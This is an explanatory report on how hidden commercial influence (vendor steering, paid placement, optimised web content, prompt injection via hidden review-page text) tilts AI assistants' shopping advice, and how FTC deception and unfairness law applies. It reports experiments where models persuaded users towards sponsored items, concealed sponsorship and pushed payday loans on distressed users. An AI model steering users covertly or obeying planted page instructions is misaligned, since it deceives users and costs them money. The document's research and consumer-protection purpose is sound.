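# Consumer protection law and hidden commercial influence on AI recommendations

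## What is hidden commercial influence on AI recommendations, and where is it found?

Hidden commercial influence on AI recommendations means that an AI assistant's advice is tilted, in a way the person asking cannot see, towards a product, service or investment from which someone profits. An assistant here is any conversational AI system that answers consumers' questions or acts for them, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot, and the vendor is the company that offers it to the public. Shops, magazines and search engines mixed advice with selling long before assistants existed, and consumer law has rules for all of them. Those rules mostly assume that buyers can tell an advertisement from advice once it is labelled. But an assistant typically writes a single answer, and several parties can affect its wording without leaving any sign that they did.

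Suppose a user asks which robot vacuum to buy for a small flat with a dog. A mid-priced one would suit them best, but the assistant recommends a more expensive one. Any of four things could explain this.

1. The vendor, or a company affiliated with it, makes or sells the dearer vacuum, and the vendor has set up the assistant to favour it.
2. The manufacturer pays the vendor, by a fee or a commission on each sale, and gets the mention in return. This is paid placement.
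3. The manufacturer pays the vendor nothing. It fills the web with comparison pages and product descriptions written so that assistants will cite them, a practice that marketers call generative engine optimisation.
4. An outsider hides a line of text in a review page, invisible to human readers, telling any assistant that reads the page to name this vacuum as the best buy. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

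The user reads the same sentence in each case, but the cases differ in who arranged it, who was paid and who knew. A vendor that favours its own vacuum or sells the top spot does so knowingly. Both are forms of steering, which means designing or instructing an assistant so that its answers favour an aim other than the user's. A vendor may not know when a manufacturer's flattering web page or an attacker's hidden text has influenced its assistant.

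### Points of entry

An assistant's answer draws on several ingredients, and different people control each of them.

| Where influence enters | Who controls it | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and fine-tuning | The vendor and, indirectly, anyone whose text ends up in the data | Nothing |
| System prompt | The vendor, or a business that builds on the vendor's model | Nothing, unless the vendor publishes it |
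| Retrieved pages | Site owners write them; the vendor's search system picks among them | Usually some citations |
| Product feeds, outside tools and ranking | Sellers and tool operators supply the items; the vendor sets the order | Product cards and links, without the ranking rule |
| Stored memory | The vendor, with some settings for the user | Often the stored facts, rarely their effect on an answer |
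| Advertising slot | Advertisers bid; the vendor selects | An ad, with a label if the vendor adds one |

An assistant's language model first learns from a very large body of text. If reviewers all over the web praised a vacuum brand, the assistant may mention it more readily, without anybody having planned it. The vendor then adjusts the model's behaviour with smaller, targeted rounds of training, called fine-tuning, and could deliberately reward answers that bring in revenue. *OpenAI’s New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that without access to the training data or the fine-tuning process, users cannot audit whether a vendor has nudged responses towards one product.

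The system prompt, a block of instructions that sits ahead of every conversation, is easier to use. One added sentence about a preferred brand could reach every user today and be removed tomorrow. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of conflicts between a company's interests and the user's, and found that a majority of models put the company first in many of them. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product almost twice as expensive 83% of the time, and GPT 5.1 brought up sponsored options that disrupted a purchase 94% of the time. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), which re-examined the flight-booking part of that work, describes the company's instruction as a soft nudge, yet most of the twenty-three models followed it.

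For many shopping questions, the assistant also searches the web, copies text from some of the pages into its working context and writes from that. Site owners, the vendor's search system and the vendor's contracts all affect which text it uses. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Google both have agreements for real-time access to Reddit, and that OpenAI's partnership with the publisher Axel Springer makes Politico and Business Insider available to ChatGPT. Users see citations, but vendors do not fully document how search selects sources or how each source contributes to the answer. When the same researchers put identical product questions to ChatGPT and Gemini, on average only 5.4% of the web domains displayed were common to both, and in 76.7% of comparisons none were. A manufacturer practising generative engine optimisation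 therefore has a different set of pages to influence for each assistant. Hidden instructions on a web page can also enter this way, because the model receives the page's text and the vendor's own instructions as one stream of words.

Product feeds are catalogues of prices, pictures and stock levels that sellers send to the vendor in a fixed format. Assistants can also fetch products through outside tools, often over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to external services. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, surveyed 101,363 open MCP endpoints in November 2026 and found evidence of advertising on 579 of them (0.57%). Such advertising is rare but poorly marked. Of 6,499 ads they examined, 9.3% carried an explicit sponsored label, and 42.2% lacked all five features they checked for (a label, the advertiser's name, the reason for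 selection, the commercial relationship, and separation from ordinary results). About 65% of the links hid their destination. Even a labelled ad reaches the assistant only as text, and whether the ad or its label appears in the answer depends on the model.

Tool operators placed at least half of the ads themselves, mostly as affiliate links, which earn a commission for the person or company identified in the link. Pouryousef and colleagues did not verify that commissions were paid. Any commissions would go to the tool's operator, not the assistant's vendor, so the arrangement falls somewhere between paid placement and a seller paying the vendor nothing.

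Stored memory, the notes an assistant keeps about a user from earlier conversations, can change a recommendation without any sponsor. Researchers at Cisco Foundation AI and Carnegie Mellon University gave shopping agents fictional user profiles and ran 325,000 experiments on 13 models. According to The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (2026), the flights Claude Opus 4.8 suggested to rich users cost on average $198 more than those it suggested to poor users. Some of this tailoring may suit the user, but a person who asked for the cheapest flight or vacuum would have no reason to suspect that a remark about their salary months earlier had led the assistant to suggest a more expensive one.

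The advertising slot differs from all of these because the vendor can keep it separate from the answer. It also accounts for most of the visible money.

### What vendors offer in late 2026

In May 2024, OpenAI's chief executive told an audience at Harvard that advertising combined with AI was "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort" (Deda, 2026, *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*). The company announced ads on 16 January 2026 and began testing them in the United States on 9 February, for logged-in adults on the Free tier and on Go, its cheapest subscription.

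OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says that ads are labeled "sponsored" and visually separated from the answer. Advertisers receive total views and clicks but not conversations. The central promise is that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026), published on launch day, gives the company's example of a grocery delivery ad that might follow an answer to a request for recipe ideas. Users can dismiss ads or ask why they saw one, and those on the Free tier can opt out in exchange for fewer daily messages.

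The system has since grown. By 31 August, ChatGPT ads were running in more than 40 countries, with annualised revenue of $1 billion (OpenAI, *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026). In February, OpenAI had said it chose among advertisers by relevance to the chat. By August, most campaigns used bidding per click or for outcomes such as sales, and advertisers could supply product feeds and target custom audiences. In October, Osmundson (2026) described a dedicated language model that interprets the user's intent over several turns of conversation, runs the auction and serves the ad, in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (2026) explains that users who accept personalisation get ads based on their activity and context from their conversations, while those who decline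 get ads based only on the current topic and a few signals such as general location and device type.

OpenAI later tested two more ad formats. On 16 September 2026, Schwartz (2026) reported in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* on a US test with selected advertisers, in which a user who clicks an ad can chat with an agent sponsored by the business. OpenAI labels that conversation and keeps it separate from the original one. Our vacuum buyer could thus get an answer about dog hair from the manufacturer's agent, in the same app and much the same style as the independent answer just before it. On 5 October, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Testing More Ads In ChatGPT* on a test of display ads, which are larger.

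OpenAI's rules on sensitive subjects have changed more than its promise of independence. At launch it ruled out ads near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* that by 12 August the company was accepting some health and finance advertisers and had changed its rules four times since March. An undated OpenAI help page now excludes ads near "personal health, mental health, or politics" and bars political ads altogether, but lets health and financial firms advertise if they meet strict criteria. The added word "personal" narrows the exclusion. Neither list of topics includes money worries, although both give only examples.

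The most detailed independent evidence on these ads comes from *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, published by Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa on 5 August 2026. They used a "sock puppet" audit, in which researchers run invented accounts and record what the platform shows them. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the team created 91 accounts modelled on neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial make-up, used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations, and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. Retail and information companies accounted for roughly 57% of the ads, most of which promoted the advertiser in general rather than a particular product. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, October 2026) discusses who sees ads on the free and low-cost tiers.

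Accounts modelled on poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to receive ads. Each additional $1,000 of median household income lowered the odds of receiving an ad by about 2%. If that rounded figure is exact, an account modelled on a neighbourhood $50,000 richer had a little over a third of the odds. The researchers found no statistically significant effect of race, but their sample was too small to settle the question. They also can't explain the income pattern, which could come from advertisers' targeting or from differences in what the simulated users talked about.

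Estimates of how often ads appear vary with what people count. Deda, who works for the search marketing company SE Ranking, ran 50,006 commercial prompts in the United States and reports that one in four showed ads and that one ad in seven was off topic. Search Engine Land reports ads on about one in five questions on the free tier, and adds that a question naming one brand sometimes brought up an ad for a competitor. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, citing the sock puppet audit, report ads in 10 to 14% of product recommendation sessions. Overall, the audit collected fewer than three ads per hundred conversations. These numbers are compatible because people asking what to buy see far more ads than people asking about anything else.

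Other vendors started earlier, and less is known about their current terms. According to Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* (2024), Microsoft had long included search ads in Copilot by November 2024 and was planning a feature that would draw on the whole conversation rather than just the latest question. Google announced ads in AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, in October 2024. It extended them to desktop computers in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by that December, according to *Just Ask for a Table*. Perplexity, an AI search company, began experimenting with ads in 2024. In early 2026, Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) listed Google's AI Mode and Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus among the products with ads. Amazon is the clearest example of a vendor whose assistant could favor its own products,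 since it sells its own brands in the shop that Rufus serves. Meta appears in the record mainly as a recipient of data. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite research showing that ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity all share consumer data with companies such as Meta, Google and TikTok for advertising and analytics.

Commissions on purchases made inside a chat can also give an AI vendor an incentive to favor some products, even if no advertisement appears. In September 2025 OpenAI let logged-in users buy from merchants including Etsy, Shopify and Walmart without leaving ChatGPT, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads* (2026). If a vendor takes a commission on such sales, it earns more when it recommends a vacuum that the user can buy in the chat than when it recommends one available only elsewhere.

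Anthropic, by contrast, has made the absence of ads a selling point. Its campaign line was that ads are coming to AI, "But not to Claude" (University of Colorado Boulder, March 2026). In *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* (2026), Forrester doubts that this will last, arguing that OpenAI's chief executive changed his mind about ads and that rising costs will push Anthropic towards the same decision. Even if Anthropic stays ad-free, that rules out only one of the four cases. An assistant without ads can still favour its vendor's other products, and it still reads web pages that sellers and attackers have written for it.

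### Beside the answer and inside it

Labelled ads below AI answers are well documented, but there is much less evidence on whether advertisers influence the answers themselves. The sock puppet audit found that ads were "clearly separated" from the text of ChatGPT's responses, which agrees with OpenAI's description of its layout. The audit does not show whether the text is independent of advertisers. Testing that would require comparing answers with and without an advertiser's payment, and outsiders cannot remove the payment. For now, the public has only OpenAI's word that the answers are independent.

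Commercial influence is easy to build into an AI's answer. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) made a chatbot that worked personalised product ads into its responses. Later research has refined the technique. A prompt in *NaiAD* (2026) asks for an ad "seamlessly woven in, virtually undetectable", and *AdSteer* (2026) includes a grading scale that gives its best mark to a product mention that does not interrupt the reader at all. Together with the results of Wu and colleagues, these laboratory systems establish that a vendor could already sell the recommendation itself with little engineering, but they are not evidence that any large vendor does.

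Schneier on Security describes rampant speculation among people who believe they have seen paid placements in ChatGPT's answers. A single odd recommendation proves little, though, because assistants are inconsistent even without advertisers' influence. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues submitted 117 real shopping questions three times each in September 2026. Whether an assistant called some product the "best" changed between repetitions for 27 to 40% of questions, depending on the assistant, and the recommended products often changed as well. ChatGPT stated a personal preference ("my pick would be") in 79% of the responses that named a product, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. Such confident wording has no commercial motive behind it, but a paid recommendation would do most harm if it were phrased this way.

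Some influence falls between the labelled ad and the secretly sold answer. It has entered deployed systems, but its effect on the final text is harder to trace. Pouryousef and colleagues, for example, found ads in the tool results that reached the assistant, but did not measure what it then told the user. Another example is generative engine optimisation (GEO), now an ordinary marketing service. Southern's article ran beside a banner for a free webinar on the "GEO playbook" behind the pet-food brand Freshpet's citations in AI Overviews. Outsiders have also planted instructions, and their campaigns raise separate questions of liability.

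The boundary may also move. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that it would explore letting businesses interact with consumers in "more native ways" in ChatGPT. *Advertising in AI systems* (2025), a position paper, warned that without safeguards, commercial content in generated answers could become impossible to distinguish from objective information.

### Five legal ideas

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, considers a representation, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning something likely to affect the consumer's choice. The FTC does not have to prove intent. If a vendor promises independent answers and then sells the top recommendation for robot vacuums, a court can test whether the promise was true.

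A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. It does not have to involve a misleading statement. Overpaying by $40 for a vacuum is a small loss for one buyer, but such losses can add up to substantial injury across very many buyers.

A material connection is a tie between a seller and an endorser that consumers do not expect and that could affect how much weight they give the endorsement. Payment is the usual example, but free products and family ties also count. American rules require endorsers to disclose material connections. This requirement leaves open whether an AI assistant can be an endorser.

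European law on unfair commercial practices applies to traders, meaning any person or company acting for business purposes and anyone acting on their behalf. It forbids misleading or aggressive conduct towards consumers, or conduct contrary to professional diligence, if it is likely to distort their decisions. The vendor and the vacuum manufacturer are traders, but someone who plants hidden text as a prank is not.

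A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty in another person's interest. Trustees, lawyers and, in the United States, investment advisers owe this duty, but shop assistants do not. An adviser can breach it by choosing which of two suitable products to mention based on commission, even if everything they tell the client is true.

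## Do users notice the influence, and do labels protect them?

Outsiders cannot test ChatGPT's answers for paid influence, but researchers can build their own shopping assistant, instruct it to favour certain products and record what people choose. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro did this with 2,012 people in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026). Most participants did not notice the steering, and a "Sponsored" label made little difference to what people chose.

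### The e-book experiments

The participants were regular e-book readers in the United States. Each browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles and picked one to receive afterwards. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so sponsored books were on average no better than the rest. A person indifferent to sponsorship would therefore choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Salvi and colleagues preregistered both experiments, fixing their predictions and analysis before collecting data.

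In January 2026, one group used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. A second group talked to an assistant that also put sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. A third group used an assistant instructed to talk people into the sponsored books. In February, the researchers added two versions of this persuading assistant. One warned people beforehand that the chatbot would promote some books and showed a "Sponsored" label beside each of those books. The other was instructed to hide its intent. Every assistant ran on one of five models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b, Claude Opus 4.5 or DeepSeek v3.2.

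| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Active persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with label and warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

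The chat format had little effect by itself, since the difference between search placement and chat placement could be chance. Sponsored choices more than doubled when the models were told to persuade, and the five models did not differ significantly in how well they did so. A vendor could put the same instruction in its system prompt to promote its own product or a paying seller's. The experiments do not cover web pages written by sellers or text planted by attackers, where the vendor has given no such instruction.

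Under active persuasion, about 80% of the books that people suspected of being sponsored were sponsored, so the low accuracy scores come mainly from people who suspected nothing. Suspicion was even rarer when the assistant hid its intent, and hardly more people noticed bias than in the groups that faced no persuasion. Hiding its intent also cut the assistant's gain over search placement roughly in half.

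### Why the label changed so little

The label and the warning together lowered sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. This does not prove that labels are useless, because the margin of error runs from a drop of about 15 points to a rise of about 4, and the labelled and unlabelled groups took part in separate experiments two weeks apart. Everyone who saw the labels also got the warning, so the results cannot separate their effects.

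The transcripts suggest why a label would have difficulty protecting users. Salvi and colleagues classified the assistants' sales tactics and found that they almost always praised sponsored books. But the tactics most closely associated with users choosing a sponsored book made the alternatives look worse, either by adding caveats about unsponsored books or by describing them in a flat, perfunctory way. Descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer. Outright false claims were rare. Because the models picked their own tactics in each conversation, the association doesn't prove that the tactics caused users' choices.

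A "Sponsored" tag on the more expensive vacuum would show the buyer that its maker had paid, but nothing would mark a needless warning about the mid-priced model's battery. The assistants in the experiment used almost the same tactics with the label as without it, and occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

Some people don't notice the label. Tang and colleagues tested their chatbot on 179 people, who got no ads, unlabelled ads, or ads with a "Sponsored" button that opened an explanation. About half of those shown the button didn't notice it, and only four clicked on it. Most people in the ad groups noticed products or brands, but many took them for ordinary suggestions, and some thought the advertising links were references. When the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, participants rated answers containing unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers with no ads. The chatbot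 worked the design tool Canva into one participant's cover letter, though that person noticed and objected. The FTC's website hosts slides of the published version, *Ads That Talk Back*, by Tang, Sun and colleagues.

Even when people take in a disclosure, it can lower their opinion of an assistant without changing what they do. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested banners above a sycophantic chatbot, meaning one that flatters users and agrees with them. A banner that only identified the chatbot as an AI did not detectably change how people saw it. Banners that warned of sycophancy lowered trust and perceived objectivity by only 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, and they did not weaken the chatbot's influence. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2026 experiment by Qin and colleagues in which an ad disclosure on a product that users were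 looking for reduced their trust in the AI because it made the AI seem less neutral. If both results hold for shopping assistants, honest labeling will lose a vendor some trust without giving its users much protection.

### Where the label sits and what it explains

Labels affect where people want an ad to appear. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) matched an ad to each of 258 conversations and inserted it before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it, leaving the answer unchanged. People compared these versions in pairs, with and without a label, and made 18,576 judgments. The researchers converted overall preferences into scores that add up to 1 across the four positions, so a position that scores 0.25 is neither liked nor disliked.

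Without a label, people preferred an ad late in the answer (0.352) to one after it (0.281). With a label, they preferred the ad after the answer (0.364) to the one late in it (0.252). Ads at the front were unpopular either way. These readers therefore liked OpenAI's standard format, a labelled ad below the answer, best. But positions that made an ad easier to notice tended to be less popular overall, and people liked unlabelled ads most inside the answer, so a vendor that tuned unlabelled ads for user satisfaction could end up hiding them.

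Ai and colleagues measured stated preferences, not purchases. Their results apply to ads inserted into otherwise unchanged advice, not to advice that a sponsor has altered. They also found that vendors could not safely replace human testers with AI ones. Eight leading models predicted which version people would prefer, or whether they would call it a tie, and were right only about half the time at best. When the researchers swapped the order of the two versions, the models gave inconsistent answers in about 31% of comparisons.

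More detailed disclosure has shown better results. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a hidden and harmful aim, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. About half of them used an interface called DISARM, which displayed a notice after the chatbot's third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, it tagged any reply that used a manipulative tactic, and users could click the tag to see the phrase highlighted, the name of the tactic and a description of the hidden incentive behind it. Participants rated how true a statement was before and after the conversation, and the ratings of those who used DISARM moved 78% less towards the chatbot's aim than the ratings of those who didn't.

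That is a far larger effect than the "Sponsored" label had, but the experiments differ. DISARM explained the tactics as well as the motive. It also called the chatbot manipulative, a word that may have put people on guard or hinted at what the researchers expected. Its outcome was a belief rating rather than a choice of product.

The tags also depended on access to the chatbot's plan for each reply. When Smith and colleagues tried a classifier that used only the text, its labels barely agreed with those of human annotators, who agreed only moderately with each other. An outsider adding such warnings to a commercial assistant would face the same problem. A vendor that steers its own assistant can label that influence more easily because it wrote the instructions, but it cannot label influence from sellers' pages or hidden text that it does not know about.

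### What a suspicious user can do

Assistants often fail to mention that a seller has paid. In the flight-booking test by Wu and colleagues, 18 of the 23 models recommended the more expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. The average rate across models was higher for users who seemed well off (64.1%) than for those who seemed poor (48.6%). In another test, the user asked to book an unsponsored airline. When models brought up a sponsored alternative, they left out the sponsorship in 65% of cases on average, although the researchers detected no false statements about the flights.

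A vendor cannot always fix this by instructing the model to consider only the customer's interest. Many models became fairer when the researchers gave them this instruction, but in most cases GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended sponsored flights more often, frequently more than 90% of the time.

*Just Ask for a Table* repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and on two older OpenAI models from the original study. The main finding held, with the open models recommending the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials and the OpenAI models in 53.0%. The figures on concealment are less reliable, because both studies used another language model to classify the replies. When three models classified the same 1,000 replies in the replication, one classified 5% as hiding the sponsorship, and the other two classified about a third that way.

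The replication then tested prompts that users could write to protect themselves. The most effective, at most about twenty words long, asked the assistant for a neutral comparison table of every flight and then the cheapest acceptable choice. It reduced the rate of sponsored recommendations to 1.0% on the open models and to zero on OpenAI's. Asking the assistant to act as an independent travel adviser was much less effective, leaving the rate on the open models at 20.1%.

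The table request also tells the assistant how to choose, and that instruction may account for most of the request's effect. Asking for the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule, without a table, cut the rate on the open models to 2.4%. Such a rule suits a choice between two similar flights. But somebody who needs a vacuum for a small flat with a dog cares about size, noise and hair as well as price, and a steered assistant could still choose which of those features to put in the table. The user must also think to ask, and in the book experiments, fewer than a quarter of the people facing unlabelled persuasion noticed any bias.

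Payday loans, which are small, short-term and very expensive, are the most worrying exception. The researchers had users describe serious money trouble to assistants that had been instructed to promote payday lenders. In the replication, the open models promoted such loans in 958 of 1,000 trials and the OpenAI models in 200 of 200. In the original study, every model tested did so at least 60% of the time, except Claude 4.5 Opus, which almost never did. *Just Ask for a Table* argues that people in financial distress are in no position to compare offers, but it did not test the table request on loans. Claude's result suggests that safer training is possible, and such training would protect users who do not know what to ask.

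### Were the book readers worse off?

Some evidence from the book experiments also favours the vendors. After choosing, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead, and more of them should have taken the money if the assistant had pushed them into books they did not want. Between 37.6% and 38.7% of people in the three persuasion groups kept the book, compared with 33.1% after search placement and 30.3% after chat placement. None of these differences was statistically significant. People who used a chat version also rated the experience more highly than those who searched, though they were no more confident that the book suited them.

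The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. The share of people keeping their book fell by 1.2 points after search placement, which could be chance, and by 3.2 points after chat placement. It fell by about 5 points in each persuasion group, a net loss of roughly one in eight of the people who had been keeping their book. People who had seen the labels reacted as strongly as those who had not, so they apparently learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

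On the most favourable reading, the assistant acted like a good bookseller by interesting people in a book they might have overlooked. Most of those who wanted the book still wanted it once they knew why they had heard of it. Salvi and colleagues think the models created genuine conviction.

But steering had little chance to harm participants in this experiment. The assistant picked sponsored books from the five closest matches to each request, so a sponsored book was often about as suitable as its rivals. Participants spent none of their own money, so they could not overpay. Most preferred $1 to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, so they can't have cared much which book they got. The study also covered only one shopping session and one type of product. A more expensive vacuum or a bad loan could cost people far more, and a buyer who never learns about the cheaper option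 may be content after overpaying.

### Three legal questions

Under US law, whether hidden steering is legal depends largely on whether it misleads a reasonable consumer, whether it is material, and whether the consumer could reasonably have avoided it.

The evidence that steering misleads people is strongest when the steering is undisclosed. More than three-quarters of the people under active persuasion reported no bias, and some users of Tang and colleagues' chatbot assumed that it mentioned brands because they were popular and trustworthy. Labelled steering is harder to judge, because sellers may lawfully persuade people, and someone who reads "Sponsored" and takes the book anyway may have fully understood the label. Still, 60% of the people who got both the label and the warning reported no bias. Some may have felt that openly labelled promotion does not count as bias, but a vendor could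 not safely assume that its label had corrected the impression of neutral advice.

Materiality is more open to dispute than the jump from 22.4% to 61.2% suggests. The jump shows that persuasion changes choices, but a vendor's lawyers would ask whether knowing about the sponsorship changes them. They could point out that the labelled group chose sponsored books almost as often. A regulator could answer that many people in that group had not taken in the label, so their choices reveal little about what informed consumers would do. The later explanation is a better test, and it led some people to give up a book they had decided to keep, though the effect was modest. People also say that they care, although the evidence here comes from a survey of only 48 people. In that survey, described in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), more than a third of the comments about ads in AI answers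 raised trust and objectivity, including worries about hidden advertisements.

A vendor could argue that users can avoid the harm by asking for a comparison table, which is free and takes seconds. But that only helps people who already suspect the assistant, and the experiments found few who did. Warning everyone did not solve the problem either. Salvi and colleagues conclude that labels are necessary but far from sufficient, and suggest separating recommendations from commercial aims, auditing system prompts or restricting the tactics that shopping assistants may use. A regulator alleging unfairness would still have to prove substantial injury, and none of these experiments measured what steering costs people who are spending their own money.

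## When is undisclosed steering deceptive or unfair under United States law?

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Congress left those terms open, so they cover AI assistants as well as older products. The FTC explained how it interprets "unfair" in a 1980 policy statement and "deceptive" in a 1983 one, and Congress later wrote the unfairness test into the Act. Under these tests, a vendor that promises independent advice and then lets a manufacturer pay to influence it has little defence. The law is much less settled for a vendor that promises nothing, or that favours its own product.

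### Promises, implications and silence

A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably. The FTC doesn't have to find anyone who was misled, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) points out.

A vendor's own statements are the easiest evidence of deception to use. OpenAI tells users that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. This is an express factual claim, and the FTC presumes that express claims are material because companies seldom make claims they expect customers to ignore. If OpenAI made that promise while letting a manufacturer buy the robot vacuum recommendation, the FTC would mainly have to prove that the payment changed the answer.

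The promise literally covers only ads, not a commission on vacuums that people buy inside the chat or a model that OpenAI has trained to prefer its own products. The FTC looks at the overall impression a claim leaves, so it could argue that readers take the promise to mean that nobody's money affects the answers. That would be an implied claim, which is harder to prove than an express one.

The FTC can find that an ad implies a claim without outside evidence when the implication is obvious. Kraft advertised that it used five ounces of milk in every cheese slice. The FTC found that this implied each slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk, although processing removed about 30% of the calcium. A federal appeals court agreed in 1992 that the agency did not need a survey to show that the ad implied this claim. When the meaning is less plain, the FTC needs outside evidence of how people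 understand the ad. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) traces this rule through several decades of cases, including one against ECM BioFilms in which consumer surveys supplied the evidence. Sayyed ran the FTC's Office of Policy Planning from 2018 to 2021.

If a user describes a small flat and a dog, and the assistant replies that its pick would be a certain vacuum, a judge might well find it obvious that the reply implies the pick is based on the user's needs. The vendor would answer that a "pick" is an opinion, and the FTC generally doesn't act against opinions. But under the 1983 statement, that restraint depends on consumers understanding the opinion's source and limits. A buyer who doesn't know that the manufacturer paid for the pick lacks that understanding.

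A seller is less likely to be found deceptive for saying nothing about a product than for telling half the story. In 1984 the FTC decided a case against International Harvester, which had failed to warn farmers adequately that hot fuel could spurt from its tractors' tanks and burn them. The Commission found the conduct unfair but not deceptive, because the company had not created a false impression that its silence left uncorrected. An assistant that recommends a product without disclosing a payment for the recommendation is in a weaker position than International Harvester, because it has spoken about the product and the omission changes how people understand what it said.

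### Paid search results and paid rankings

The FTC first faced a version of this problem in 2001, when the consumer group Commercial Alert complained that seven search companies were mixing paid results with unpaid ones. FTC staff took no formal action, but in June 2002 they wrote to search companies asking them to mark paid results clearly and to explain any programme in which sites paid for inclusion. In June 2013 staff wrote again, to the main general search engines and 17 popular specialised ones, because ads had become harder to tell from ordinary results. Staff reasoned that people expect a search engine to rank unpaid results by relevance, so moving a result up for money is advertising.

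In the 2013 letter, staff also asked search engines that read voice search results aloud to say which ones were ads. An assistant's situation is similar, because a single written answer has no coloured box or side column for paid material, so the disclosure has to be in the answer or right beside it. Still, the letters were staff advice, and no court has ruled on whether they describe the law correctly.

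The Commission itself adopted a broader version of the principle in December 2015, in its *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements*, published in the Federal Register in 2016. The statement covers promotional messages that sellers have "integrated into and presented as non-commercial content" (FTC, 2016). Such an ad is deceptive if its form leads people to think that it is independent or that someone other than the advertiser is speaking. Telling people that an article is an ad after they have clicked on it may be too late. The statement summarised decades of earlier cases rather than making a new rule. If a manufacturer pays to place a sentence about its vacuum in an assistant's answer, that sentence fits the statement's description of such messages very well.

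The closest enforcement case is against LendEDU, which ran a website comparing student loans, personal loans and credit cards. It told readers that its information was objective and unbiased, and that payments did not affect its rankings. According to the FTC's complaint of February 2020, lenders could buy higher positions and better star ratings. The FTC also alleged that 111 of the company's 126 Trustpilot reviews came from its employees, their families and friends, or other associates. LendEDU and three of its managers agreed to stop making such claims and to pay $350,000, and the FTC made the order final that May.

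The legal analysis changes very little when recommendations come from an assistant instead of a website. A vendor that calls its assistant's recommendations independent but sells the top spot has done what LendEDU allegedly did. However, LendEDU settled, so no court tested the FTC's theory. LendEDU had also expressly promised independence, and a more careful vendor might not.

A sum of $350,000 would also do little to deter a vendor with advertising revenue of $1 billion a year. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for its first violation of Section 5, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court took away the agency's usual way of winning refunds in court. The main sanction for a first offence may therefore be an order to stop. Breaking that order would expose the vendor to civil penalties.

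In May 2023, FTC staff applied the same ideas to generative AI in a blog post called *The Luring Test*. They wrote that chatbots and similar tools must keep paid material clearly separate from the rest of their output, and that users should know when an answer steers them to a product "because of a commercial relationship". They treated assistants as more dangerous than ordinary web pages because people tend to think machines are impartial, and because a chatbot that uses "I" and emojis can make people feel that it is on their side.

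The May 2023 staff post is the clearest statement anyone at the FTC has written about paid answers, but it carries little legal weight because staff posts do not bind the Commission. Neither of the two commissioners who voted on the agency's 2026 AI proposal was in office when the post appeared, and it is unclear whether they would stand by it.

### When the vendor sells the product itself

In the search letters and the LendEDU case, the money came from outside companies. A vendor that steers users to its own vacuum has no advertiser or payment to disclose, so a rule about paid placement may not cover it at all.

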